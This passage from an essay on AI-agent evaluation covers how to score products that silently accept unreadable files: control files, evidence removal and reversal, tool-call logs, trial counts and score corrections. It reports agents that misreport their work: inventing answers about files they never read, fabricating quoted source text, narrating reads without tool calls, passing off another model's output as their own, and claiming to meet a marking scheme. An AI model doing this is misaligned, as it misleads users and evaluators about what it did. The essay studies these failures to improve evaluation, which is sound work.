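For Biomni, the open questions in the subset were harder than average and the multiple-choice questions were easier. Biomni and BixBench-Agent are practically tied on the subset, differing by only one question in multiple choice. But a biologist with large datasets would find them far from equal, because BixBench-Agent may crash. If it had crashed on all 28 open questions outside the subset and scored the minimum of 1 on each, it would have averaged about 1.6, compared with Biomni's 2.58. Panigrahi and colleagues are open about why they used the subset, and it shows how well the three agents reason about small datasets.

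A common subset also lets one product's failures remove tasks on which other products did well. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) provides an example, although its failures involved output files, not unreadable inputs. In that study, 13 models repeated the analyses from 20 published biology studies, starting from the raw data. A program compared the resulting files with the published ones and gave zero for any file that was missing, empty or unreadable.

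Claude Opus 5 came seventh with a score of 0.406, largely because it broke the format rules on three of the 20 tasks. On one, it used its own column names instead of the required ones, so the grader treated those columns as missing. When Koch and colleagues dropped the three tasks for every model, Opus 5 rose to second with 0.455, just behind GPT-5.6 Sol with 0.458.

Most of the other models had followed the format rules, and some lost good results when the recount dropped those tasks. The published averages imply that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 0.6 on the three dropped tasks and Opus 5 about 0.13. The recount is a reasonable estimate of how well Opus 5 analyses data when formatting isn't a problem. It would be a poor basis for the main ranking, since it removes tasks because one model failed them. Koch and colleagues put it in an appendix and kept the zeros in the main results.

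If a comparison excludes every file that at least one product can't process, a vendor could exploit this rule by making its product reject the kinds of file its rivals handle best. The organiser could get the same result by adding a product that supports very few kinds of file.

Deciding on exclusions before running any product prevents some of this. In *The Era by Eon Benchmark*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on questions about a fictional company's records. They started with 67 candidate questions and removed 34 before running any model. Eight needed operations that the test didn't support, and 26 concerned documents and other unstructured files that this version of the test didn't provide. Every model then received the same 33 questions.

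They also kept faults in their test setup separate from the models' failures. Before asking any questions, their software checked that each simulated business application was serving the right records. If one wasn't, they would report its questions as "not asked" rather than as failures by the model. This is sensible, because a broken test affects every product and can't be used to judge any of them.

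Fixing exclusions in advance stops evaluators from choosing tasks based on the results, but the remaining tasks may still be unrepresentative. Gruenbaum and colleagues removed 34 questions, 26 of which involved documents, so their ranking is not evidence of how well the models handle documents. An organiser who knows the products well could also predict which exclusions would help a product they favour.

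The mix of tasks can determine how products rank even when every product can process every input. *AgentIF-OneDay* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial agents in December 2025 on 104 everyday tasks, 62 with attached files and 42 without.

| Agent | All 104 tasks | 62 with attachments | 42 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 0.645 | 0.646 | 0.644 |
| Genspark | 0.635 | 0.691 | 0.551 |
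| ChatGPT Agent | 0.626 | 0.666 | 0.566 |
| MiniMax Agent | 0.562 | 0.603 | 0.502 |

Manus leads overall and on the tasks without files, but Genspark leads on the tasks with files, where Manus is third. Files came with 60% of the tasks. If that share had been above about 67% and the average scores had stayed the same, Genspark would have led overall. The paper reports no case of any of the four agents silently accepting a file it couldn't read, but the leader can depend on the share of tasks with files even without such cases. If a fifth agent that accepted no files had joined the comparison, a common subset would have kept only the tasks without files, and Manus would have led by almost eight points.

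Manus scored nearly the same with and without attachments, but the two groups contain different tasks, so the scores don't establish the exceptional robustness that Chen and colleagues describe. The other three agents did better on the tasks with files, which suggests that those tasks were easier. If so, Manus's equal scores could mean it is relatively weak with files. To test robustness, an evaluator would have to give each agent the same task twice, once with the information in a file and once in the message.

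### Reporting coverage next to conditional accuracy

An evaluation can publish two numbers instead of choosing between counting unprocessed inputs as failures and dropping them. Coverage is the share of inputs that a product processed, and conditional accuracy is the share of those that it got right. Multiplying the two gives the score with unprocessed inputs counted as failures. In the opening example, A scores 63% (90% coverage times 70% conditional accuracy) and B scores 51% (60% times 85%).

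Readers can't tell from the two numbers, 90% and 70%, how the products compare on the files both can process. They couldn't work out, for example, that A got 90% of those files right. To allow that comparison, the evaluator has to publish the result for every input and mark failures instead of leaving them blank.

Gruenbaum and colleagues didn't use these terms, but they published enough detail to calculate similar figures. They asked each model 33 questions three times, for 99 attempts per model, and separately counted the attempts that ended without a usable answer. These attempts usually ended early, for example because the model ran out of tool calls, so they aren't cases of unreadable input, but they affect the ranking in the same way as unreadable files would.

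| Model | Attempts with a usable reply (of 99) | Correct, missing replies counted as failures | Correct, missing replies dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86 | 76.8% (1st) | 88.4% (1st) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99 | 69.7% (2nd) | 69.7% (6th) |
| GPT-5.5 | 83 | 66.7% (5th) | 79.5% (4th) |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 72 | 55.6% (8th) | 76.4% (5th) |

When missing replies are excluded, GPT-5.6 Sol falls from second to sixth because it always gave a usable reply and so gains nothing from the exclusion. Qwen, which most often failed to finish, rises from eighth to fifth. These rankings are uncertain whether or not missing replies are counted. Only three of the 36 pairs of models differed by more than chance could explain, and all three included GPT-5.4 Mini, which came last.

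A reader who wants a single ranking still has to decide how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 69 correct answers and 17 wrong ones. GPT-5.5 gave 66 correct answers and no wrong ones, and abstained or failed to finish on the rest. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −w, and no answer scores 0, then GPT-5.6 Sol scores 69 − 17w and GPT-5.5 scores 66. GPT-5.5 is the better choice if w is more than 3/17, or about 0.18. A wrong answer is probably worse than that for someone preparing a company's accounts, but it may not be for someone brainstorming.

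Vendors can game this kind of report too, most simply by advertising only the better of the two numbers. Diagnocat's maker could truthfully say that all of the product's jaw classifications were correct, and omit that there were only three. A vendor can also raise coverage by accepting files that its product barely processes. If a product reads one page of a 40-page contract and reports no error, the contract counts as covered unless the evaluator checks what the product read.

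## How to find out whether a product read the file

An evaluator needs to know which files a product read to work out its coverage, but the replies of a product that reports no errors don't show this. Asking the agent is little help, because agents shown a marking scheme and asked whether they met it will find a way to answer yes, according to *Designing an agent reading test* (Carey, 2026). An agent's running commentary can be just as unreliable. *Friction Note*, an undated log of tests on the coding agent Windsurf Cascade, describes a run in which Gemini 3.1 narrated reading a web page piece by piece but made no matching tool calls. The output file it presented as its own was identical to one that another model had saved earlier in the session.

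Tests that don't rely on the agent's own claim to have read the file are better. An evaluator can ask for content that the agent could know only by reading the file, change the data and see whether the answer changes, or inspect a record of the agent's tool calls. Choosing tasks that nobody can do without the file also helps.

### Control files

A control file is one the evaluator creates with content that a product can know only by reading it. For example, the evaluator could write a lease and pick the monthly rent at random, to the cent, between $1,500.00 and $3,500.00. There are about 200,000 possible rents, so a product that correctly gives the rent as $2,437.18 has almost certainly read that line.

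A single fact tests only one part of the file. A longer control can have a random number on the first page, another on the last, one in a chart and one on a scanned page, to show which parts the product read. Carey's test for agents that read web pages works this way, with 16 of its 20 points awarded for "canary tokens", unique strings placed where agents tend to lose text. Two agents can both score 12 even if one never reaches the end of long pages and the other misses text inside tabs. Carey considers the pattern of missed tokens more interesting than the score.

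Evaluators can also use existing files if they have their own copies to check the answers against. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) used 299 public files collected from popular websites, of which 226 were XML files, such as lists of a site's pages, and 73 were plain-text files that sites publish for language models. Between September and November 2026, the researchers gave each file's address once to services from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google that let a model read web pages. They asked for the file's first three lines, word for word, and told the service to say so plainly if it couldn't read the document.

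Google's service read 34% of the files when tested with the small model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and OpenAI's read 24% with GPT-5 mini. The two services differed more in how they explained their failures.

| What happened when the service didn't read the file | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The reply quoted the service's own fetch error | 0 | 192 |
| The reply reported an error from the website | 0 | 16 |
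| The reply gave no reason | 151 | 17 |
| The service was busy, timed out or stopped for another reason | 46 | 2 |
| Total not read (of 299) | 197 | 227 |

OpenAI's service read fewer files, but its replies usually included the error "Unsupported content-type", from which a developer can work out what to fix. It refused 98% of the XML files and read 95% of the plain-text ones. Google's replies gave no cause, so the researchers had to look for one in the pattern of failures. Google's service refused every file that websites had labelled "application/xml" but returned content for most of those labelled "text/xml". Both labels mean XML, so the label itself probably determined whether the service read the file. An evaluator who tried only one label would have drawn the wrong conclusion about XML.

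The 46 Google runs that ended because of capacity, a timeout or an unclear result aren't evidence about file types. Without them, Google read about 40% of the files. Marking also needs to tolerate changes in formatting. xAI's service rarely refused a file, but it returned 47% of the "text/xml" files flattened into a single line, and a strict script would count those as unread.

This test has some weaknesses as a way to detect silent acceptance. The first line of an XML file is often a standard header, which a model can guess, so Chen and colleagues counted a reply with only the header as partial. Returning three lines from the top also doesn't show whether the product read the rest of the file. The biggest problem is that the prompt invited the service to report failure. Most users don't include that invitation, and without it, a product that reported failure in the test may still guess.

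The wording of a prompt can greatly affect how often a model describes a file it hasn't received. When Asadi and colleagues asked models about images they hadn't supplied, all the models confidently described the images more than 60% of the time on average. Adding instructions of a kind common in evaluations raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. An evaluator should therefore use the same instructions for the control files as for the real comparison.

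### Removing or reversing the evidence

Control files show what a product can read, but not whether its answers to real tasks came from the files. To check that, an evaluator can rerun a task without its file, much as *SilentProbe* repeated searches without a filter. Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six benchmarks and tested four models, which kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average when the prompt didn't mention the removal. Accuracy fell markedly when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a guess. To estimate credit without reading (g), an evaluator should therefore remove the file without saying so in the prompt, because the model in a silent product also gets no notice that the file is missing.

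Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, went further and also reversed the evidence. They tested AI agents that analyse biological data, using 18 multiple-choice questions based on published studies of individual cells. For each question they chose a statistic that determines which answer the data support, and then made three edited versions of the data:

- a version with the rows and columns shuffled and the labels renamed, which leaves the evidence intact
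- a version with the deciding evidence removed
- a version that supports a different answer

One question asks which of four genes identifies a type of cell that lines blood vessels, and the answer is PECAM1. The researchers removed the evidence by deleting PECAM1 from the data, and separately reversed it by swapping PECAM1's values with those of another option, PAX7. They ran six agents on this question, 16 runs in all, and every run gave the right answer with the original data. All 16 still chose PECAM1 after the deletion. One agent noted that the gene wasn't in the dataset and chose it as "the only option left". After the swap, 11 runs still chose PECAM1 and five chose PAX7, which the altered data supported.

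The results across all 18 questions were similar. The last column below shows what Zhang and Li call evidence-grounded accuracy. An agent gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly with the original data, changes its answer or reports a problem when the evidence is removed, and switches to the newly supported answer when the evidence is reversed.

| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
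|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

The Claude models ran in Claude Code and the GPT models in Codex. The sixth agent, Biomni, did about as well as the others. Chance variation doesn't explain the changed answers, since for the Claude models shuffling the data changed no more answers than rerunning the same task. The least accurate model had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, partly because it often changed its answer after the deletion without reporting that anything was missing. Under a stricter rule that requires such a report, every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

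All of these agents could open the data, but they seem to have ignored the changes mainly because of prior knowledge. On ten questions about genes, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name with a meaningless code, in both the data and the question. Accuracy without the data fell from 87% to 27%, close to chance, but accuracy with the data barely changed. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. An evaluator using this test to detect reading should therefore use invented names wherever possible.

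Even a wrong answer can be evidence that an agent read the file, which is useful when a task is so hard that there are few correct answers to test. Zhang and Li also used four synthetic genetics problems, on which Opus 5.5 got 42% right and Haiku none. For these, they changed the data and checked whether the agent's own answer changed in the right way. For instance, swapping the patient and comparison groups should reverse the sign of an estimated difference, even if its size is wrong. The answers passed this check about as often as two runs on the same data agreed.

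Neither the benchmark's score nor the judging models detected much of this. After the evidence was gone, the Claude agents still received 77% of the available credit. After a reversal, a run that followed the data would outscore one that ignored it only about 11% of the time, partly because the researchers deliberately kept the old answer key. But two judging models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did about as badly (12% and 10%), although they could see a condensed record of the analysis. When the researchers told the judges that matching the key wasn't enough, the figures rose to 83% and 73%.

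Another remedy was to add the option "the provided data are insufficient". This more than halved the credit that the Claude Code agents earned after a deletion, without lowering their accuracy with intact data. It didn't help with reversed evidence, because reversed data still support an answer.

These tests take a lot of work. Of the benchmark's 193 questions, only 22 could be settled by a single statistic from the supplied data, and in four of those the data didn't support the official answer. Small mistakes can also reveal the change. During development, one agent found a file name left inside a compressed file and worked out from it that the researchers had swapped two genes. After that, Zhang and Li ran every version, including the original, through the same program before saving it.

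### Records of what the agent did

A log of the agent's tool calls can reveal failures that correct answers hide. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, found this while choosing models for a service at the chipmaker Infineon that extracts figures from component datasheets. One model, Qwen, gave correct values for every test claim, so an accuracy check passed them all, but it had not opened a datasheet and had made up the source text it quoted. A setting that forced its output into a fixed format had also prevented it from starting a tool call.

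Ye and Lin then wrote two rules that use an agent's tool calls, not the answer itself, to flag correct answers the agent may have reached without reading properly. The first flags a run in which the agent never called a tool for navigating the datasheet. The second flags a run in which it navigated but never used full-text search or table extraction, the tools it would need for a second look.

To test the rules, the researchers planted 50 silent failures. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice on each of 25 claims from three datasheets, once without the navigation tools and once without the checking tools, and replaced each answer with a correct value. Checking accuracy alone caught none of these failures, while the rules caught all 50 and flagged none of 207 ordinary correct runs by three models.

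The perfect detection rate is less impressive than it looks, as Ye and Lin acknowledge, because they created the failures by removing exactly the tools that the rules look for. The absence of false alarms is more informative, but all 207 runs had used a checking tool, so the second rule catches only runs that depart completely from normal behaviour.

A tool call also doesn't prove that the agent read the right document. In another 100 runs with Claude and GPT-5.1, the researchers left all the tools working but made them return either nothing or text from a different datasheet. The agents gave an answer in only eight runs, and all eight answers were wrong. Six were faithful readings of the wrong datasheet. In one of these, Claude copied a row about a motor driver to answer a question about a light sensor's operating temperature. Both rules would accept such a run, because the agent navigated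 and searched as it should.

Checking quotations helps show whether a product read the file. The researchers searched the intended datasheet for each quoted passage, and this check flagged all 11 runs that had stored a quotation from elsewhere. The agent had declined to answer in five of those runs, so a flag doesn't always mean a bad answer. An exact search would also flag a correct answer if its supporting quotation was paraphrased.

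Outside evaluators often can't use these methods because they see only part of the log or none of it. Many systems also put a document's text straight into the model's context, so the model can read every page without making a tool call. A missing call is strong evidence that the agent didn't read the file only if the evaluator knows that the agent had no other way to get the content. A log is most useful when it includes what each tool returned, since a "read file" step can appear as successful whether the tool returned 40 pages or an empty string.

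### Tasks that need the document

Good task design makes it easier to tell whether a product read the file, because an agent that can't read it is less likely to answer correctly. *GDP.pdf* applies this idea to professional documents such as leases, insurance policies and floor plans. Its 100 questions were written by people working in ten fields. Garre, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) rejected any question that could be answered from general knowledge, and kept a question only if at least two leading models had made a serious mistake on it, such as inventing a claim or missing the decisive evidence.

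Each model received the original PDF through its maker's API, with no text extracted beforehand and no tools. The scores therefore reflect each company's own file handling, which a customer using the same API would also get. As of July 2026, the best of 17 models passed 30.7% of the questions and the worst passed 2%. To pass, an answer had to meet every item in the question's rubric, so an agent couldn't pass just by formatting its answer well and guessing a few details correctly. The benchmark's average rubric score gives partial credit, so an agent can raise it more easily without reading the file.

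A wrong answer on *GDP.pdf* is weak evidence of whether the model received the document, because the questions are so hard. The leading model failed more than two thirds of them, often because it found the right page but misread a table or missed a footnote. *GDP.pdf* is a good test of professional reading, but testing whether a file arrived requires an easy question.

Some of its questions ask for something the document doesn't contain, and the model has to point this out. This is a sensible test of honesty, but a model that received a blank page might also say the information isn't there. These questions are therefore hard to reconcile with Garre and colleagues' rule against questions answerable without the PDF, unless the rubric requires a detail from the document, such as which section is redacted.

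Evaluators should check their own judgement of which questions need the file. They can give the questions to several models without the files and drop any that a model answers correctly. Using several models matters because they know different things. Ahmed and colleagues tried five models on questions about images in ten domains, and at least one of the five answered 46% of the questions correctly without the image. The benefit of seeing the image ranged from about 1 percentage point in one domain to 77 in another. Some of the correct answers may have been luck, so it is better to repeat the screening than to drop a question after one correct answer.

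### A protocol for one file type

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether several products can read scanned leases, and what they do when they can't. The evaluator needs three files, all called lease.pdf. One is a readable scan with a random rent. Another is a corrupted copy that no product can read. The third is a valid PDF with one blank page. (A file of zero bytes might not get past the upload check, so it wouldn't test the later steps.)

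1. Make a new set of files for each trial, each with a different random rent. Use the same software for all of them, and check that a person can read the rent in the readable scan.
2. To corrupt the copy, keep the opening bytes that identify it as a PDF and overwrite the rest with random data. Light damage isn't enough, because an agent might repair the file.
3. Start a new conversation for each file, with memory switched off, and upload the files in random order.
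4. Ask an ordinary question, such as "What is the monthly rent?" Don't mention a test or invite the product to admit failure.
5. Record the date and time, the product's version and settings, the full reply, any error and whatever log is available.
6. Classify each reply as the right rent, an honest error, an abstention or an invented rent.
7. Repeat with at least ten sets of files, spread over several days.

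A tester can also paste the text of the lease into a message once or twice. If the product can't find the rent there either, the problem isn't the file.

The new rents in step 1 and the new conversations in step 3 prevent a product from passing with an old answer. In one test in *Friction Note*, three of five agents pointed to a file left over from an earlier run instead of writing their own. Step 4 uses an ordinary question because Carey found that agents try harder when they recognise a test, for example by retrying or using other methods.

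The three files together distinguish between products that would look the same with only one.

| Readable scan | Corrupted copy | Blank file | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right rent | Error or abstention | Abstention | The product reads scans and reports failures |
| Right rent | Invented rent | Invented rent | It reads scans but doesn't report failures |
| Error or abstention | Error or abstention | Abstention | It can't read scans and reports this |
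| Invented rent | Error | Abstention | It notices broken and blank files but silently accepts scans |
| Invented rent | Invented rent | Invented rent | It silently accepts all three |

The fourth row shows why a corrupted file can't replace a readable one. A converter may crash on random data and produce an error, but return empty text for an intact scan without reporting one. The blank file shows what the model does when it gets no text. If a product abstains on the blank file but invents a rent for the scan, the model probably receives something from the scan, such as garbled characters, that it treats as a document.

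Evaluators should compare a wrong rent with the one in the lease before counting it as invented. If the rent in the lease is $2,437.18 and the product answers $2,437.13, it almost certainly read the scan and got one digit wrong.

### How many trials

If a product correctly reports a detail it couldn't have guessed, such as the rent in a lease, that one answer is enough to show that it can read the file type. Failures are harder to interpret, because a product that can read scans only some of the time may fail several times in a row.

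Let p be the chance that the product reads the file in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of no successful read in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten trials this gives about 0.26. A product that read 26% of such files would fail ten times in a row only about one time in 20.

| Trials with no successful read | Upper bound on the reading rate |
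|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

If a product fails all n trials and n is large, the 95% upper limit on the share of scans it can read is about 3/n. Some evaluations make only three attempts, and three failures can't rule out that the product reads half of all scans. Ten failures are enough to rule out that it usually works, but a product that reads one scan in five would still fail all ten about 11% of the time. With 30 trials, that chance is about 0.1%.

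By the same arithmetic, a product that reads all ten files probably has a reading rate above 74%, so it could still miss one file in five.

The rate of silent acceptance is uncertain too. If a product reads none of the ten scans, invents a rent for seven and abstains on three, the estimated rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%. Ten scans are enough to show that the product often invents rents, but not to rank it against another product that invents five in ten.

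Repeated trials are weaker evidence if they aren't independent. Ye and Lin's 207 runs without a false alarm would put the false-alarm rate below 1.4% if the runs were independent. But they came from only 25 claims, each tried several times with three models. Counting each combination of claim and model once raises the bound to 4%, and counting each claim once raises it to about 11%. For the same reason, uploading ten different scanned leases is a better test of whether a product can read scans than uploading one lease ten times, because that lease's font or page size might be the problem.

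Testing four products on five file types, with three files per type and ten repetitions per file, takes 600 trials. An evaluator who only needs to know whether a product can read a file type at all can stop at the first correct answer and keep the longer runs for types where the product keeps failing.

### What can still go wrong

An evaluator can establish that a closed product didn't read a file but often can't find out why. The upload, the converter, a length limit or the model could be responsible, and a generic message like Google's doesn't show which one was. The cause often doesn't matter for scoring, but it does if it was temporary. Spreading the trials over several days helps to detect temporary causes.

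Products also change during a study. Partway through Ye and Lin's study, a change to the server that hosted Qwen stopped the model from making proper tool calls when the required answer format was long. Every request still returned a success code, and Ye and Lin couldn't repeat their earlier runs under a later version of the test. An evaluator can check for such changes by running the control files before and after the main comparison. If the results differ, the product probably changed in between, and nobody can tell which scores belong to which version.

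If an agent converts difficult files on only some attempts, an evaluator can't tell from the control results which of its answers in the main comparison came from a successful conversion. The evaluator can get some evidence for every run by adding a random reference number to each real task file and asking the agent to include it in its answer. However, an agent could read the number and little else, and the unusual request may make it more careful than usual.

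A clean control file can also be easier to read than the benchmark files. A product that can read a crisp scan of a one-page lease may still fail on a faded 40-page contract with handwriting in the margins. Controls made by changing a figure in copies of the benchmark files are better, although they take longer to prepare.

Finally, vendors may tune their products to controls they know about. Users benefit if a vendor improves its scan reader to pass the test. But a vendor could also make the product recognise the test's lease template and send it to a better reader, or return an error for it while still guessing about other leases. New random rents don't prevent this, because the template stays the same. The evaluator can publish the method and old examples, keep the current files private, and vary the layout, wording and file names between rounds. The vendor still receives the private files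 when the evaluator uploads them, so it is safest to use each set only once.

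## Whether to exclude, correct or penalise a silent product

If tests show that a product invents answers about files it can't read, the evaluator can exclude it from the comparison, publish a corrected score, or deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose three products each attempt 100 tasks, 20 of which come with a scanned PDF.

| Product | 80 tasks without scans | 20 tasks with scans | Raw score |
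|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 right | Reads the scans, 10 right | 60% |
| Q | 56 right | Returns 20 errors | 56% |
| R | 56 right | Can't read the scans, reports no error, 5 right | 61% |

R comes first, although it read none of the scans and did no better than Q on everything else.

### The argument for leaving it out

The argument for excluding R is that its score mixes credit it earned by reading with credit it didn't earn, that nobody can separate the two, and that publishing the score would rank R above products that deserve a higher place. If all three claims are true, the evaluator should leave R out.

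R's score is mixed, since five of its 61 points come from scans it never read. But the scores of products that can read everything are also mixed to some degree. Zhang and Li's agents could open their data and still usually gave the expected answer after the researchers had removed the evidence for it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model had to sign off a mathematical proof with a faulty step. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and didn't mention the change. The paper suggests, cautiously, that the model recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one in the file. Some of P's ten right answers about scans could also come from prior knowledge. Excluding every product with a mixed score might therefore leave few to compare.

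An evaluator with task-by-task results can separate the two kinds of credit in this example. If control files show that R never reads scans, all its credit on those 20 tasks is unearned, and the evaluator can remove it. A stricter grader can also separate some of it. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 systems on simulated customer-service work and checked the agent's reply on 402 of the tasks. In 650 runs, about a tenth of all runs on those 402 tasks, the reply passed but the agent had failed some other requirement. One agent ran the same $15.50 checkout twice, which doubled the customer's loyalty points. A grader that read only the reply would have passed it, but the benchmark also checked the customer's records.

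Separation becomes difficult when a product reads some scans and not others, or when the evaluator has only a total score.

Publishing R's raw score would indeed misrank P, which did more of the work by reading the files. But the misranking comes from counting R's five lucky answers, so correcting the score fixes it and keeps R in the table. The argument therefore supports exclusion only when the evaluator has no reasonable way to correct the score.

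### The case against exclusion

Exclusion hides a failure that buyers need to know about. If R is missing from the table, a reader can't tell whether it invented figures, its vendor declined to take part, or nobody tested it. Exclusion would also favour R over Q, whose 20 errors readers can see.

*Friction Note* handles a similar case better. One test gives an agent a web page whose raw code the agent cannot retrieve directly. The tester records whether the agent discloses this, fabricates a result or reuses an old file, and treats that behaviour as the finding. A comparison can also put such a finding next to the main score, so that readers can decide which matters more. Princeton's *Robustness on GAIA*, a leaderboard for agents that answer general research questions, lists accuracy beside a measure of how well it holds up under faults, structural changes and reworded prompts. The most robust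 agent answered only 37.8% of the questions correctly, while the fourth most robust answered 74.7%.

Exclusion also throws away valid results. R's 56 right answers on the other 80 tasks are as good as Q's, and a firm that never handles scans would have no reason to prefer Q.

Excluding a product also gives the evaluator a lot of discretion. They have to decide whether one invented answer in ten is enough to exclude it, or five, and an evaluator who has already seen the scores could choose a threshold that removes a product they dislike. Even honest evaluators may classify the same runs differently. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) had two language models and two groups of people review the same 104 runs that benchmarks had marked as failures. The share of those verdicts considered wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%, depending on the reviewer.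 The set was deliberately hard, because it included every run on which the two models had disagreed, but borderline cases of silent acceptance are hard as well.

The best reason to exclude R anyway is that many readers look only at the ranking and will miss a warning in a footnote. An evaluator can address this by showing R's results without ranking it. SV-COMP, an annual competition for programs that look for faults in software, already does this for other reasons. According to *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026), the organisers also run tools that no team currently supports and tools that mostly select and run other tools. They mark both kinds in the tables and leave them out of the rankings.

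No published comparison appears to have excluded a commercial agent for silently accepting files it could not read. The closest practice is in *PhoneValue-Bench* (2026), which tests systems that inspect used phones, but it excludes inputs rather than products. Its ranking leaves out uploads with missing views, blurred screenshots or unreadable diagnostics, even when a system gives an answer for them. A separate test covers these uploads and allows a system to abstain or ask for human review.

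Removing damaged uploads stops a system from gaining rank by guessing about them, and it keeps every system in the comparison. But the ranking applies only to good uploads, and the paper doesn't report how many uploads were removed for each reason. This approach would be harder to apply to the scans that R can't read, because P can read them, whereas a damaged upload is bad for every system.

### Correcting the score

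The simplest correction is to count a task as failed whenever the product is known not to support the task's file, whatever it answered. R then loses its five points and ties with Q on 56%. The evaluator could instead keep only the 80 tasks that all three products can process. The two methods rank the products differently because the first measures performance on all the tasks and the second only on those with files every product can process.

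| Method | Order | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | R 61%, P 60%, Q 56% | How many answers match the key, however the product got them? |
| Unread files counted as failures | P 60%, Q and R 56% | How much of the whole workload can the product do by reading the files? |
| Common subset | Q and R 70%, P 62.5% | Which product is best on files they can all read? |

P ranks first by one method and last by another, and a buyer can choose between the methods by estimating what share of their tasks involve scans. P gets 62.5% of ordinary tasks right and 50% of tasks with scans, while Q gets 70% and 0%. P is therefore the better choice if more than about 13% of the buyer's tasks involve scans.

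Dropping only the tasks that returned an error would produce a fourth ranking, with Q on 70%, R on 61% and P on 60%. *WebCoderBench* (2026), which grades web applications written by models, leaves out cases that its tools couldn't score, partly because their number doesn't differ greatly between models. That is a reasonable condition for excluding cases, though some of them were the model's own fault, such as a page that never finished loading. Q and R don't meet the condition, because Q has 20 errors and R has none.

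Counting R's unread files as failures assumes R read none of the benchmark's scans. Control files can give good evidence of this, but if R converts an occasional scan successfully, the correction takes away points it earned.

#### Estimating the unearned credit

An evaluator who has only R's total score can't remove the five answers one by one. The alternative is to run the 20 tasks again with an unreadable file in place of each scan. R's average credit on these runs is an estimate of g, the credit it gets without reading. With u as the share of tasks that have unread files,

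corrected score = raw score − ug = 0.61 − (0.2 × 0.25) = 0.56

This also assumes that R read none of the original scans. If R read a share r of them, the unearned credit is only u(1 − r)g, so subtracting ug would penalise R too much.

Another assumption is that R handles the substitute as it would a real scan. A corrupted file might cause an error where an intact scan wouldn't, and the estimate of g would then be too low, leaving R with some unearned credit.

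The estimate is also noisy. With 20 tasks, the standard error of g is about 0.1, or two points in the corrected score. If R had got seven right in the second round instead of five, its corrected score would be 54%, and it would appear worse than Q. Counting the unread tasks as failures avoids this noise, so it is the better method when task-by-task results are available.

The same test would be informative for P. If P answered three of the 20 questions correctly without the scans, reading them added about seven right answers, not ten. Subtracting R's guesses but not P's would be odd, at least when measuring how much each product gains from reading. The cleanest solution is to choose tasks on which g is close to zero for every product.

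#### Publishing bounds

If the evaluator doesn't know whether R reads scans at all, it is more honest to publish a range. R scores 56% if all five of its right answers about scans are treated as unearned, and 61% if all five are treated as earned. Neither bound requires an estimate of g. P's 60% lies inside the range, so the results don't show whether P or R is better.

More control trials can narrow the range. After ten failures in a row, R's reading rate could still be as high as 26%. That would be about five of the 20 scans, enough to account for all five right answers, so the upper bound stays at 61%. After 30 failures in a row the limit is about 10%, or two scans on average. If R earned at most two of the five answers, its upper bound is 58% and P is ahead. (This is approximate, because R could have read more than its average number of scans in the main test.)

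### Penalising wrong answers

Counting unread files as failures leaves Q and R tied on 56%. Most buyers would prefer Q, because R also gave 15 wrong answers that looked as though they came from the scans. A penalty for wrong answers would account for this.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses p points, and an error or abstention scores 0. A product that answers a question about an unread file can expect to score

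g − (1 − g)p

This is positive only if g is greater than p/(1 + p). Below that, the product would do better to report an error.

| Penalty for a wrong answer (p) | Guessing pays if g is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 15 | 0.94 |

R's g is 0.25, so its guesses lose points on average if the penalty p is above a third of a point. The penalty has to be much higher for tasks that are easy to guess. If "no" is the right answer to 90% of the questions about unread leases, always answering "no" gains points on average unless p is at least 9.

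The formula shows when guessing stops helping, but a penalty doesn't necessarily put the products in the right order. With p = 1, P scores 20 (60 right and 40 wrong), Q scores 32 (56 right and 24 wrong) and R scores 22 (61 right and 39 wrong). Q is now ahead of R, as it should be, but R is still ahead of P. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because P has one fewer right answer and one more wrong answer than R. P loses ten points for its mistakes on scans that it did read, while Q avoids that risk by not reading them.

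A more targeted rule would penalise only wrong answers about files that the product is known not to have read. With p = 1, P keeps its 60 points, Q keeps its 56, and R drops to 46. This gives the same order as the corrected score but also separates Q from R. The rule depends on good control tests, because a mistake about what R can read would now lower R's score even more.

A penalty can also lose its effect if the benchmark doesn't allow negative scores. In *AgentIF-OneDay*, 27.2% of the rubric criteria are penalties for critical mistakes, but a task's score can't fall below zero. An agent that can't read an attachment therefore risks nothing by guessing, because the worst it can score is the zero it would get for reporting the error.

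### How two competitions penalise wrong answers

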